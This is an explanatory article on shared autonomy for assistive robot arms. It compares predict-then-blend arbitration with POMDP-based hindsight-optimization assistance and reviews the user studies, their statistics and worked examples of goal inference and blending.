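# User studies comparing POMDP-based assistance with predict-then-blend shared control

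## Steering a robot arm that must guess what you want

In shared autonomy, also called shared control, a person and an automatic system control the same robot at the same time. In direct teleoperation, only the person's input moves the robot. Much of the work on shared autonomy concerns robot arms for people with limited use of their own arms. The robot arm is mounted on a table or wheelchair. Its user steers it with a joystick or a simpler device, and software adds motion so that steering takes less effort. The software usually has to infer from the steering which object the user wants to reach. Since 2015, researchers have run user studies comparing two ways of helping when the user's goal is uncertain. Their results are hard to interpret without knowing how people steer these arms and how experimenters evaluate the help.

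### Modes and mode switches

A hand can move through space in six independent ways. Three change its position (forward and back, left and right, up and down) and three change its orientation. Yaw swings the hand left or right, pitch tips it up or down, and roll twists it about its long axis, as when turning a key. Opening and closing the gripper is a seventh movement. A joystick has only two axes, or three if the stick also twists, so makers of assistive arms sort the movements into groups called modes. The joystick controls one mode at a time, and the user presses a button to change modes. Roboticists call this scheme modal control and each change a mode switch.

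A good example is the Mico, an assistive arm that Kinova sells. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, gave participants a Mico with a two-axis joystick and three modes, each controlling two movements. Newman, Aronson and colleagues (2018) list these pairs in *HARMONIC*, a public dataset of people steering a robot arm in a similar feeding task. The first mode moves the hand in the horizontal plane, the second controls height and yaw, and the third controls pitch and roll. One button cycles through them. Someone who wants a fork above a marshmallow, pointing down, slides it over the plate in the first mode, lowers and turns it in the second, and tips it in the third. If the fork is then slightly too high, they must press the button twice to return to the second mode.

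Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa measured how much time people spend switching control modes in *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*. Six able-bodied people used a Mico arm to dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew a jar, and they spent 17.4% of their time changing modes. That figure counts all the time the joystick stood still before and after a switch, so it includes thinking as well as pressing the button. A single switch took between one and a little over three seconds on average, depending on which two modes it connected. Practice did not seem to help much, as participants got no significantly faster at switching over half an hour and more than 100 switches.

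Six novices are a small sample, but three people who used Kinova's JACO arm at home every day made a similar complaint in interviews. They found it hard to remember which mode the arm was in and often left tasks such as eating to their caregivers.

Cycling through groups of movements, or modes, with a single button is still the most common control method in teleoperation systems, according to *LAMS* (2025), a paper on automatic mode switching. Its version needs four modes because it includes the gripper. In *Point and Go*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) redesigned the modes so that the user first points the gripper and then drives it along the line in which it points. They report 31% shorter completion times and 33% fewer mode switches, which suggests how much the ordinary modes could be improved.

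### Goals and beliefs

In these studies, the goal is the object or bite of food the user wants. Cameras can locate the candidates, so the software has a list of possible goals and lacks only the user's choice. Javdani and colleagues assume that the goal stays the same throughout an attempt, though the user may reach it in several ways, such as grasping a cup from the side or from above.

The belief is the set of probabilities that the software currently assigns to the possible goals. They add up to one, and they change with every input from the user according to Bayes' rule:

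$$p(g \mid u) = \frac{p(u \mid g)\,p(g)}{\sum_{g'} p(u \mid g')\,p(g')}$$

Here *p(g)* is the probability of goal *g* before the input, and *p(u | g)* is the probability that a person who wanted *g* would give the input *u*. Calculating *p(u | g)* requires a model of the user. Javdani and colleagues assume that people steer roughly efficiently, so an input is less probable the less efficiently it moves the arm toward *g*.

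Suppose a plate holds three bites, at the left, middle and right, and each has a one-third probability of being the one the user wants. The user pushes the joystick to the left. The model gives this push a probability of 60% if the user wants the left bite, 30% if they want the middle one and 10% if they want the right one. The belief then becomes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After a second push with the same likelihoods, it becomes about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

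This calculation uses only the user's own inputs. If the software also counted its own added motion, it would move the arm towards the most likely goal, treat that movement as new evidence for the same goal, and become more certain without learning anything from the user. A harder problem is that the user's inputs are often uninformative. When the possible goals are close together, like bites of food on one plate, the first inputs fit all of them about equally well, so the belief stays spread almost evenly across them.

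Javdani and colleagues give two reasons for not simply asking users what they want. Many goals lie on a continuum, such as where on a table to put a cup or how large a bite to cut, and users cannot specify them precisely. They also cite earlier work in which having to state intentions explicitly made the collaboration less effective. Some users cannot easily answer a question. *Independence in the Home* (2023) describes Henry, a man with quadriplegia who does not speak, and who steers a robot with head motions and changes modes with single, double, triple and long mouse clicks.

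These reasons apply more to daily life than to the experiments, where participants could easily have said which of three objects on a table they wanted. In the feeding experiment by Javdani and colleagues, participants did say aloud which bite they wanted before steering towards it, but the researchers used the answer only to score whether the participants got that bite.

One drawback of inferring the user's goal is that the user normally cannot see the software's belief about the goal. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Is My Robot Thinking?* that the arm's motion may not reveal which goal the software has inferred, so the user must guess whether to correct it.

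The software therefore has to act on a belief that may be wrong or undecided, and the studies compare two ways of doing so. In predict-then-blend control, it picks the single most likely goal and mixes its own motion towards that goal with the user's input, giving itself more weight as its confidence rises. In POMDP-based assistance, it treats the goal as unknown and chooses the motion that lowers the expected remaining cost over all the candidate goals at once. The name comes from the partially observable Markov decision process, a model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden.

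### How researchers set the methods against each other

Most of these experiments have a within-subjects design, in which every participant uses every method. Javdani and colleagues report two experiments on steering an arm. In the first, 10 people grasped three objects once with each of two methods. For the second, the feeding experiment, they recruited 23 people to fetch five bites with each of four methods. Belsare and colleagues had 25 people use six interfaces in each of two tasks. Some people are better with a joystick than others, and comparing each person's results across methods removes most of the effect of that difference. Hoffman and Zhao (2020), in a guide to experiments in human-robot interaction, note that this design needs fewer participants than one that assigns a separate group to each method.

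When each participant tries every method, the order of the methods can affect the results. Participants learn, get tired, and may react to the first robot behaviour they see mainly because it is new. Researchers therefore counterbalance, varying the order across participants so that no method always comes first or last. Four methods can be ordered in 24 ways, and Newman and colleagues fully counterbalanced their study with 24 participants. The feeding experiment of Javdani and colleagues is also described as fully counterbalanced, but it recruited 23 people, so at least one order must have gone unused. This small flaw is unlikely to explain a large difference between methods.

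What participants know and have practised beforehand matters too. Javdani and colleagues called the methods "method 1", "method 2" and so on, and explained none of them. In the feeding experiment, people practised for five minutes with direct teleoperation only, so they began without having tried any form of assistance. In the grasping experiment, they tried both methods first, and the labels did little to disguise them because one method helped from the start and the other did not. Belsare and colleagues, by contrast, told participants which interface they were using.

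Hardly any of these participants were the intended users of such an arm. Those in the feeding experiment were able-bodied, and all ten in the grasping experiment had experience in robotics.

### What they measure

Some measures come from the robot's logs. Completion time in the grasping experiment ended when the hand closed. In the feeding experiment it covered only the alignment of the fork above the bite, because the robot speared and served the food by itself with every method. Total joystick input adds up the magnitude of the joystick movements over an attempt, as a stand-in for effort. It leaves out button presses, so researchers who use modal control count mode switches separately. The grasping experiment had no mode switches, because two joysticks together covered the three directions in which users moved the hand. The feeding experiment also measured success rate, the share of attempts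 in which people got the bite they wanted.

Other measures come from questionnaires. After using each method, participants rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with statements such as "I felt in control". Answers to that item are the usual measure of control authority, the extent to which the person rather than the robot determines the motion. In the two experiments, participants also rated their agreement that the robot did what they wanted, that they could do the tasks quickly, and that they would like to use the system.

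Ratings of this kind may not show which method a participant prefers, because a polite participant can give every method a 5. Researchers therefore also ask for a direct comparison. In the grasping experiment, participants marked their preference on a scale from 1 (one method) to 7 (the other), with 4 meaning no preference. In the feeding experiment, they ranked all four methods from best to worst. A ranking reveals preferences that ratings may blur, but it does not show how strong they are.

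Researchers still disagree about many aspects of how to design and analyse rating questionnaires like these. Such questionnaires appeared in more than half of all papers on human-robot interaction between 2016 and 2019, according to *Four Years in Review* (2020), a review of statistical practice in the field. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether the step from 3 to 4 means as much to a participant as the step from 6 to 7. Javdani and colleagues avoid this problem with statistical tests that use only the order of the ratings.

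### What a significant difference means with 10 to 25 people

By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the methods did not really differ. It is not the probability that the methods are equally good. An experiment with four methods has six possible pairs to compare, and each comparison adds another chance of a false positive. Javdani and colleagues use the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are several pairs to test.

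Small studies are prone to the opposite error, missing a difference that exists. A study's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, calculates that a comparison of two methods within the same people needs more than 50 participants to reach that power when the effect size is 0.4. Effect size here is the average difference between the methods divided by the standard deviation of the individual differences. By the same kind of calculation, 25 people are enough to detect an effect size of about 0.6, while ten are enough only for an effect size of about 1, which is very large by the standards of psychology.

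When a study with ten participants finds no significant preference, it has not shown that people are indifferent, since it could easily have missed a moderate preference. If such a small study does find a significant difference, the true difference may well be smaller than the measured one. This is because the averages of small samples vary widely and the large deviations tend to be the ones that reach significance, as Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022) explain in *Have I Got the Power?*. Of the 68 experiments they examined from two robotics conferences, only five reported a statistical power calculation.

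Percentages from small studies can also mislead. When Belsare and colleagues asked 25 participants which interface they preferred for a sorting task, 8% (two people) chose direct teleoperation and 4% (one person) chose shared autonomy with no display of the robot's guess. The other 22 chose versions that showed or announced the guess.

### Why time and preference need separate measures

User studies need to ask participants which method they prefer, because people do not always prefer the faster one. Hoffman and Zhao recommend combining observed measures with participants' reports, and warn that the two may agree only weakly or even conflict. Completion time does not show whether the arm moved in a way that alarmed the user. Perceived effort can also stay high when measurable effort falls. Pascher, Kronhardt and colleagues (2023), in *In Time and Space*, note that earlier systems for remapping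 the joystick automatically had reduced the number of mode switches without significantly reducing perceived workload.

Herlant and colleagues found such a split between preference and speed in a simpler experiment. Thirteen people steered a simulated robot across a flat map, and in some trials the software changed modes for them. They significantly preferred this help to switching by hand, yet completion times did not differ significantly. The researchers had expected the help to be faster, but afterwards they thought the result unsurprising because the software switched modes at about the points where people already did. Preference correlated strongly with how fast each method seemed to the participants (a correlation of 0.89). Perceived speed evidently differs from measured speed, which is a good reason to ask people whether they could work quickly even when the robot's logs record the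 exact time.

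## Predict-then-blend control and what its users preferred, up to 2013

The standard version of predict-then-blend control comes from *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012). Dragan and Srinivasa noticed that most existing methods for helping people steer robot arms in effect averaged the motion the user commanded with the motion the robot would have made by itself. For example, a method that pushes the arm away from obstacles gives the robot's motion a constant weight, while one that takes over when the hand comes close to an object switches that weight from zero to one. They called the general scheme policy blending, where a policy is a rule for choosing the next motion.

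### The controller step by step

The first step is to predict the goal, and the simplest prediction is the object nearest to the hand. This ignores where the hand came from, which is often a useful clue. Dragan and Srinivasa also tested a method that compares the user's route so far with the best possible route to each object. If *S* is the starting position and *U* the position the user has now reached, it picks the goal *G* that maximises

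$$P(G)\,\frac{\exp\left(-C(S \to U) - C^*(U \to G)\right)}{\exp\left(-C^*(S \to G)\right)}$$

Here *P(G)* is the probability of the goal before any steering, *C* is the cost of the motion so far, and *C\** is the lowest possible cost of a given stretch. An object becomes less probable when reaching it through *U* would be a long detour.

Suppose that cost is path length in units of 10 cm, and that a bottle is 3 units from the start and a box 5 units. The user moves 2 units and is now 2 from the bottle and 3 from the box. The bottle is nearer, but reaching it through this point takes 4 units instead of 3, while the user is still on a shortest path to the box (2 + 3 = 5). If both objects were equally likely at the start, the box now has a probability of about 73% of being the goal.

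Next, the software computes the robot's motion towards the predicted goal. In their experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa used the path with the least joint movement. The robot's path need not resemble the one the user is steering, because the assistance is meant to do what the user wants, not to follow the clumsy commands that the interface allows.

The arbitration weight, which is the robot's share of the mixture, depends on a measure of confidence. Dragan and Srinivasa proposed one based on distance:

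$$c = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{D}\right)$$

Here *d* is the distance to the predicted goal, which is the nearest object if the software uses the simplest prediction, and *D* is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. Designers can choose how steeply the weight rises with *c*. Dragan and Srinivasa compared a timid setting, in which the weight rises with confidence but is capped below 1, with an aggressive setting, in which the robot takes charge as soon as confidence passes a threshold.

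For an example with numbers, let *D* be 40 cm, the timid maximum 0.6 and the aggressive threshold 0.3.

| Distance to nearest object | Confidence | Timid weight | Aggressive weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 cm | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 20 cm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10 cm | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1 |

Finally, the arm executes

$$(1-\alpha)\,U + \alpha P$$

where *α* is the arbitration weight, *U* is now the user's command for the next moment and *P* is the robot's. If the hand is 20 cm from the object, the user's command would move it 2 cm forward and the robot's would move it 2 cm to the left, the timid setting moves it 1 cm forward and 1 cm left. The aggressive setting moves it 2 cm left, and the user's command has no effect.

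Timid help therefore begins at 40 cm in this example, and aggressive help at 28 cm. At 50 cm the user steers alone, even if every movement so far has pointed at the same object. At close range, the formula can be overconfident. If the hand is 10 cm from each of two cups, confidence is 0.75 even though either cup is equally likely to be the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa mention using the probability of the predicted goal as the confidence instead. That would fix the two-cup case, but the software would then give little help while the goal remained unclear. Researchers who tested POMDP-based assistance in 2015 and 2017 used a predict-then-blend controller of this kind as their baseline.

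Dragan and Srinivasa proved that, except in contrived cases, the user and the robot cannot cancel each other out and leave the arm stuck permanently. If the user pushes 1 cm left, the robot pushes 1 cm right and the blending weight is 0.5, the arm stands still, but only until the user pushes some other way. To trap the arm for good, the robot would have to oppose every possible input with exactly the weight that cancels it, or command no motion while holding all the weight. The proof does not guarantee that the arm moves somewhere sensible.

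### Timid and aggressive help

Dragan and Srinivasa tested two levels of help on eight students, four men and four women, to learn how strong it should be. The students stood in front of a tracking system that copied their arm posture to a robot called HERB, so there was no joystick or mode switching. Two objects were within the robot's reach, and participants always had to grasp the farther one.

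The researchers varied the assistance setting (timid or aggressive), the difficulty of the task (a target that was easy to reach or one at the limit of the interface's range), and whether the robot's policy was right. In the "right" trials, they told the robot which object the participant wanted. In the "wrong" trials, the software treated the nearest object as the goal, so the robot headed for the wrong one until the participant's arm came closer to the correct one. After practising without help, every participant used both settings on all four combinations of difficulty and policy, in a balanced order.

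A trial took about 28 seconds on average. Hard tasks took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones, and a wrong policy added 30.1 seconds. The aggressive setting was 19.4 seconds slower than the timid one overall, but the gap differed greatly between trials with a right policy and trials with a wrong one. Dragan and Srinivasa's *Assitive [sic] Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, a two-page report on the same experiment, gives the clearest account of the preferences.

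| Task | Faster setting | Preferred setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, robot right | Aggressive, for every participant | Aggressive, for every participant |
| Hard, robot wrong | Timid | Timid |
| Easy, robot right | About the same | Opinions split |
| Easy, robot wrong | Timid | Timid |

In this experiment, people wanted strong help when the task was hard and the robot predicted their goal correctly. They did not want it when the prediction was wrong, and on easy tasks preferences varied from person to person.

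The aggressive setting was slower on average because the researchers made the robot wrong in half the trials. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help saves time overall if the robot is wrong in less than 16% of cases. That threshold implies that a wrong trial loses about five times as much time as a right one saves. Combined with the overall difference of 19.4 seconds, this works out at roughly 9 seconds saved when the robot is right and 48 seconds lost when it is wrong. These are rough figures from eight people, and the 16% would change with the layout of the objects and how quickly the user could correct a mistake. The asymmetry is plausible because a robot saves only a little time by helping someone who could manage anyway, while a robot that drags the arm to the wrong object makes the user undo that movement first.

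The effect of difficulty is less certain than the table suggests. Dragan and Srinivasa expected aggressive help to do best on hard tasks when the robot was correct, and timid help to do best on easy tasks when it was wrong. The three-way interaction between setting, difficulty and correctness was not significant (p = 0.11). They suspected that more participants would have made the effect clearer.

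Participants mostly preferred the setting that was faster for them. The correlation between time and preference was 0.66, so differences in time accounted for somewhat less than half of the variation in preference. The test treats 32 comparisons from eight people as independent, so this figure is less precise than it looks. Some participants had much stronger preferences than the time difference would explain. On hard tasks with a correct robot, several strongly preferred aggressive help that had saved them little time, because they liked its precision. On easy tasks with a correct robot, some chose the timid setting although it was slightly slower, saying they felt more in control.

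Others did not notice that they had lost control. While the aggressive setting controlled the robot, they followed its motion with their own arm and thought that the robot was matching them very well. This is a problem for any study that measures control authority with a questionnaire, because a participant can sincerely agree with "I felt in control" while the robot determines the whole motion, as long as it goes where the participant wanted.

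Participants commented that they no longer trusted the aggressive setting after seeing the robot make a mistake, and that they could not tell from the robot's motion whether it was heading for the right object. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that help should be transparent as well as quick.

They also found that the user's movements and the robot's assistance affect each other. When the robot headed for the wrong object, participants quickly moved their arms the other way, which lowered the software's confidence, and the robot began to follow them again. The researchers noted that software could detect such disagreement early by checking how the user moves relative to the robot's policy. People steered less precisely under the aggressive setting, which made their goals harder to predict. When the researchers ran both prediction methods on the recorded motions, the one that used the whole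 route identified the correct object for a significantly larger part of the motion than the nearest-object rule. Both methods did better on motions recorded under the timid setting.

Dragan later extended the idea of giving control back with Zurek, Bobu and others. Their 2021 paper, *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, considered users whose goal is not on the software's list. Distance-based confidence doesn't help in this case because it grows as the hand passes any known object. Their software returns control when no known goal explains the user's input, then learns the new goal from the motion that follows. In a user study, it outperformed earlier methods on goals missing from the list and still performed well on the others.

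In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) concluded that the arbitration weight should depend on the robot's confidence in itself, its confidence in the user, and the particular user. Their data don't support a single best setting for everyone, because on easy tasks people offered the same help wanted different amounts of it.

### Whether people trade control for speed

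By 2013 the evidence seemed to support the idea that people accept less control if they get the task done faster. The hard tasks in the HERB experiment fit this well, as does an earlier experiment in *Assisted Teleoperation Strategies for Aggressively Controlling a Robot Arm with 2D Input*. In that experiment, You and Hauser (2011) divided 22 novices into five groups, which steered a simulated arm through cluttered scenes by clicking and dragging with a mouse. Two groups had basic controls with no help. The other three had software that avoided obstacles by filtering out unsafe commands, pushing the arm away from obstacles, or planning whole motions.

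The group with the motion planner finished tasks twice as fast as any other group and rated the method highly for safety, cooperativeness and overall satisfaction. But participants with any of the three kinds of obstacle avoidance felt noticeably less in control than those with the basic controls. People evidently could be satisfied with help that left them feeling less in control. However, each person used only one method, so nobody chose between speed and control, and each group had only four or five people.

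Users of the planner indicated their goal by clicking, so the software did not have to infer it. A system Hauser published in 2013 inferred the user's goal from their steering, which is closer to the problem in shared autonomy.

The main evidence against the rule comes from people who might use such an arm. In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012) had ten people with spinal cord injuries use an assistive arm for one to two hours a week over three weeks. One group controlled the arm manually, and the other supervised an autonomous mode. At the end, the two groups took about the same time to complete tasks, and the autonomous mode required significantly less effort, but satisfaction did not rise to match.

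*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, a 2010 conference report by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, appears to describe the same study. Participants fetched six household objects from two shelves, one at counter height and one near the floor. In manual mode they controlled the gripper's position and orientation one direction at a time. In autonomous mode they clicked on the object in a camera image, and the arm reached for and grasped it. After the three weeks they filled in a questionnaire about the device's impact on their competence, adaptability and self-esteem, on a scale from -3 to +3. The manual group averaged 2.19 and the autonomous group 2.00.

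Dragan and Srinivasa overstate this work when they cite it as showing that users preferred manual control. Each participant was randomly assigned to one mode, so none of them compared the two. The difference of 0.19 is small next to the autonomous group's standard deviation of 0.67, and that group scored higher on self-esteem (1.90 against 1.70). The researchers could fairly conclude that less effort did not make people more satisfied. The best evidence for a preference is from the interviews afterwards, in which users thought they could benefit from the robot's autonomy but were satisfied with being in charge when they steered manually.

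The two reports also differ on speed. In 2010 Kim and colleagues described the autonomous group as faster, but in 2012 they called the groups' completion times at the end of the study comparable. Practice may explain this, since the manual users became much faster over the three weeks, while the autonomous group's times mainly became less variable. Most laboratory studies have only a first session, so any speed advantage they measure could shrink for people who use an arm every day.

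Kim and colleagues also found that satisfaction in the autonomous group fell sharply as the number of commands needed went up (a correlation of -0.90), while the link was weak in the manual group (-0.30). They inferred that users tolerate a decline in their own performance better than a decline in the robot's. That may be one reason people resist help. With groups this small, one unusual participant can produce a high correlation, so their inference is a hypothesis at best. It agrees with what the HERB participants reported about losing trust after a mistake.

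Dragan and Srinivasa thought that task difficulty could reconcile the two results. They suggested that participants in You and Hauser's study welcomed autonomy because their tasks were hard and it saved a lot of time, while the tasks of Kim and colleagues were easier and both modes took about as long. This fits Dragan and Srinivasa's own finding that strong help is useful on hard tasks. However, Kim and colleagues included hard tasks too. The manual group needed significantly more time and more commands to fetch objects from the low shelf than from the high one, while the autonomous group showed no such difference. If difficulty alone determined satisfaction, the autonomous group should have been more satisfied. The experiments also differed in their participants and equipment. You and Hauser tested healthy novices with a simulated arm, while Kim and colleagues tested people with paralysis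 using a real one.

None of the three experiments compared ways of handling an unknown goal. Users indicated the goal with a click in You and Hauser's planner and in the autonomous mode of Kim and colleagues, and Dragan and Srinivasa compared two strengths of the same blending scheme. The experiments give some idea of how much control people will give up, but not of how a robot should help while it is still unsure of the goal.

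### When two good commands make a bad one

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, raised a different objection to blending, that the average of two safe motions can be unsafe. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, the user steers 30 cm to the left of it, and the robot's planner prefers to pass 30 cm to the right. Either motion would clear the obstacle, but blending them with a weight of 0.5 sends the robot straight into it.

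Trautman traced the problem to an assumption that blending makes without stating it. Think of the next motion *f* as something to choose by probability. The robot should stay close to the user's command *u* and also close to its own best motion *r*. If a single bell curve describes each of these wishes, with variance *γ* around *u* and variance *σ* around *r*, then the motion with the highest joint probability is

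$$f = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma+\gamma}\,u + \frac{\gamma}{\sigma+\gamma}\,r$$

This is the blending formula, with an arbitration weight of *γ/(σ+γ)*. Blending is therefore correct when the robot has one good motion and the user has one intention. But a planner facing an obstacle has two good motions, so its probability curve has a peak on either side of the obstacle and a valley between them. Trautman's alternative keeps all the peaks and chooses the most jointly probable combination of user motion and robot motion. In the example, the robot would go left with the user despite its slight preference for the right.

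He also objected to Dragan and Srinivasa's version specifically. Their software predicts a goal from the user's inputs and plans the robot's motion towards it. Because that motion already takes the user into account, he saw no statistical justification for mixing it with the user's input again.

Predicting the user's goal makes the averaging problem less common on a tabletop. When the prediction is correct, the user and the robot are usually heading for the same place, so the average of their commands leads there too. Averaging is more likely to fail when the prediction is wrong or when there are two ways around an obstacle. If there are two cups on the table and the robot steers toward the wrong one, the blended command may send the hand toward the gap between them.

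In *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, Trautman (2016) argued that adding a collision guard to blending, so that the robot ignores unsafe commands, fails when the person has information that the robot lacks. He accepted that a guard works in some cases, such as when a startled driver jerks the steering wheel of a self-driving car. In his example of failure, a crowd is waiting in a hallway for an elevator, and the operator of a robot hears that the elevator is coming. The operator steers straight ahead, knowing that the crowd is about to clear. The guard detects only people in the way, overrides the operator and sends the robot to the edge of the hallway, where it gets caught among the people boarding.

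Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment suggests another reply, that users notice a bad blend and correct it. They did so when the robot went for the wrong object, though this took them a lot of time. Trautman supported his case with proofs and thought experiments. His proofs show that his method is optimal by a measure that combines safety, efficiency and agreement with the operator, as he models them, but not that people would do better with it or like it more. The threefold improvement in safety and efficiency that he reports comes from robots moving through crowds with no operator.

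Despite this objection, methods for combining the two commands still often begin with a linear blend, according to *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a paper on shared control for navigation. Other researchers, however, have applied Trautman's framework to wheelchairs.

Trautman's objection does not automatically favour POMDP-based assistance, because he also criticised earlier POMDP controllers for shared control, which modelled the user's likely path. To keep the calculation manageable, their designers let the robot choose only its next step, in one application from nine directions. He considered this far too restrictive for moving through a crowd.

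## Helping towards every likely goal at once: the controller proposed in 2015

Under predict-then-blend control, the user gets little or no help until the software can predict a single goal with high confidence. In a cluttered scene, that may not happen until the robot's hand has nearly reached the object. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, proposed a controller that can help earlier, because one motion often serves several goals. If three cups stand side by side at the far end of a table, moving the hand forward is useful whichever cup the user wants.

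Hauser's 2013 system already used this idea. As Javdani and colleagues describe it, the system planned the route with the lowest expected cost over all the possible goals, followed it for a while, updated the probabilities and planned again. It measured cost by squared distance, which kept the calculation simple. But with squared distance, the hand's expected cost is lowest at the average position of the goals, weighted by their probabilities. With two cups, that is usually an empty spot between them. Javdani and colleagues wanted a method that would also work with other costs.

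### The POMDP

The 2015 model describes each moment by the arm's position, which is known, and the user's goal, which has to be inferred from the user's inputs alone. Each combination of position, goal, user input and robot motion has a cost, and the best controller minimizes the expected total cost.

In a standard POMDP, the user's input counts only as an observation, so the cost does not depend on it. Javdani and colleagues included a penalty in the cost for robot motion that departs from the user's command, because earlier work, including that of Kim and colleagues, suggested that people like to keep control.

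Nobody can solve this problem exactly while a person waits for the arm to move, because that would mean weighing every possible motion against everything the user might do next and everything the software would learn from it. In his doctoral thesis, *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy*, Javdani (2017) noted that even approximate solvers for continuous motions took several seconds to choose one action. Unlike the designers Trautman criticised, Javdani and colleagues kept the full range of motions and simplified the model of the future instead.

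### The cost function

The cost at each moment depends on *d*, the distance to a target:

$$C = \begin{cases} \alpha & d > \delta \\ \dfrac{\alpha}{\delta}\,d & d \le \delta \end{cases}$$

Here *α* is a constant and *δ* is the radius within which the hand counts as near. Far from the target, every second adds the same cost, so arriving sooner lowers the total. Near the target, the cost falls in proportion to the distance, reaching zero on arrival. Javdani explains that the function has this shape because he and his colleagues saw users move quickly and steadily at first, then slow down to line up the hand.

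They chose this function by hand and presented it as a baseline that others could improve. It does not account for obstacles or the effort of pressing a button to change modes.

A target is one way of achieving a goal, such as one position of the gripper around a cup. In an illustration by Javdani and colleagues, a ball has 16 targets. The software helps towards whichever target is easiest to reach from the hand's current position, so someone who plans to pick up a cup by its rim may get help towards its side. But the software considers all the targets when it estimates how likely the cup is to be the goal, so heading for the rim still counts as evidence for the cup.

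### Inferring the goal from the inputs

The same kind of cost determines how the software interprets the joystick. If the hand is at *x* and the user wants goal *g*, the probability of input *u* is

$$p(u \mid x, g) = \exp\left(V_g(x) - Q_g(x,u)\right)$$

Here *V_g(x)* is the lowest cost of reaching *g* from *x*, and *Q_g(x,u)* is the cost if the user gives the input *u* first and steers as well as possible afterwards. The difference between them is the extra cost caused by the input. The probability of an input falls exponentially with this extra cost, so a push straight towards the goal, which adds none, is much more likely than a push in the wrong direction. The software multiplies the probabilities of all the inputs so far and applies Bayes' rule to get the belief.

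In an illustrative example, a table is seen from above with the hand at (0, 0) and two objects at (-10, 30) and (10, 30), measured in centimetres. Both objects are 31.6 cm away, and the cost is one unit per centimetre left to travel. If the user pushes straight ahead, the hand comes equally close to both objects, and the belief stays at 0.5 for each. If the user instead gives a push that would move the hand 2.2 cm to the right, the right object would be 31.0 cm away and the left one 32.4 cm. A user who wants the right object is about four times as likely to give this push as one who wants the left, so the belief becomes 0.8 for the right object and 0.2 for the left.

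Dragan and Srinivasa's 2012 rule is quicker to compute because it needs only the hand's starting and current positions, but it assumes that the user steered the hand from one to the other. That assumption is false when the robot helps from the start. Suppose the belief is 0.8 for the right object, the user lets go of the joystick, and the robot's help moves the hand at up to 5 cm/s. After two seconds, the hand is about 9 cm further forward and 2 cm further right. If the software treated that movement as the user's, the belief in the right object would rise to about 0.95. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by scoring each input separately, from the hand's position when the user gave it.

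The robot's motion can still affect the belief indirectly. Far from every object, giving no input has the same cost for every goal, so it leaves the belief unchanged. Within the radius *δ* of an object, giving no input has a lower cost for a user who wants that object than for one who wants another. Javdani notes that the probability therefore shifts towards an object when the user stays close to it. The formula does not depend on who moved the hand there, so the same shift occurs when the robot moved it.

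### Choosing the motion

Once it has a belief *b*, the software scores each possible robot motion *a* by

$$Q(b,a,u) = \sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(x,a,u)$$

Here *Q_g(x,a,u)* is the cost of reaching goal *g* if the robot makes the motion *a* now while the user gives the input *u*, and then acts as well as possible for *g*. The score is the average of these costs over the goals, weighted by the belief, and the software looks for the motion that lowers it.

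This formula is an approximation called hindsight optimization, or QMDP. Each *Q_g* assumes the robot will know the goal from the next step onwards, so the formula can underestimate the cost but never overestimate it. Suppose the hand is exactly between the two objects, 10 cm from each, and the robot considers them equally likely to be the goal. Hindsight optimization counts the cost of a 10 cm trip, because it assumes the robot will know which way to go. If the robot got no more clues and found out only on arrival whether it had the right object, it would travel 10 cm half the time and 30 cm the other half, an average of 20 cm.

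The controller assumes that the goal will become known whatever the robot does, so it never moves the robot just to discover the goal. A controller designed to gather information might nudge the hand towards one object to see whether the user objects. Javdani and colleagues considered it an advantage that theirs does not, because they expected people to find such tests frustrating. They also argued that the user steers all the time, which provides the information anyway. This second argument is weaker for a user who sits back and lets the robot work.

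The software must also make some assumption about what the user will do for the rest of the attempt. Javdani describes several options. The software could simulate many possible sequences of inputs, simulate only the most likely one, or assume that the user finishes the task without help. For steering the arm, he and his colleagues chose the simplest, which they call "robot takes over". The user is assumed to let go of the joystick, leaving the robot to finish at a constant speed. If *k* is *α* divided by that speed, adding up the cost along the way gives

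$$V_g = \begin{cases} k\left(d - \delta/2\right) & d > \delta \\ k\,d^2/(2\delta) & d \le \delta \end{cases}$$

The system needs no simulation and can update the belief and the motion 50 times a second. The calculation does not involve predicting the user's future inputs, so mistakes in the user model can distort the belief but not the calculation itself.

The software then moves the hand in the direction in which the expected cost falls fastest. For the simple cost function, the resulting motion is

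$$u + s\sum_g b(g)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{d_g}{\delta}\right) e_g$$

where *s* is the speed of full help, *d_g* is the distance to goal *g* and *e_g* is an arrow of length one pointing at it. Each distant goal adds a velocity towards itself in proportion to its probability, however far away it is.

### What happens with two objects

In the earlier scene, the hand is at (0, 0), the two objects are 31.6 cm away, and full help towards one object moves the hand at 5 cm/s. With equal belief in both objects, the leftward and rightward parts of the help cancel out, and the hand moves straight ahead at about 4.7 cm/s. When the belief in the right object is 0.8, the forward speed is still 4.7 cm/s, and the help adds about 0.95 cm/s to the right.

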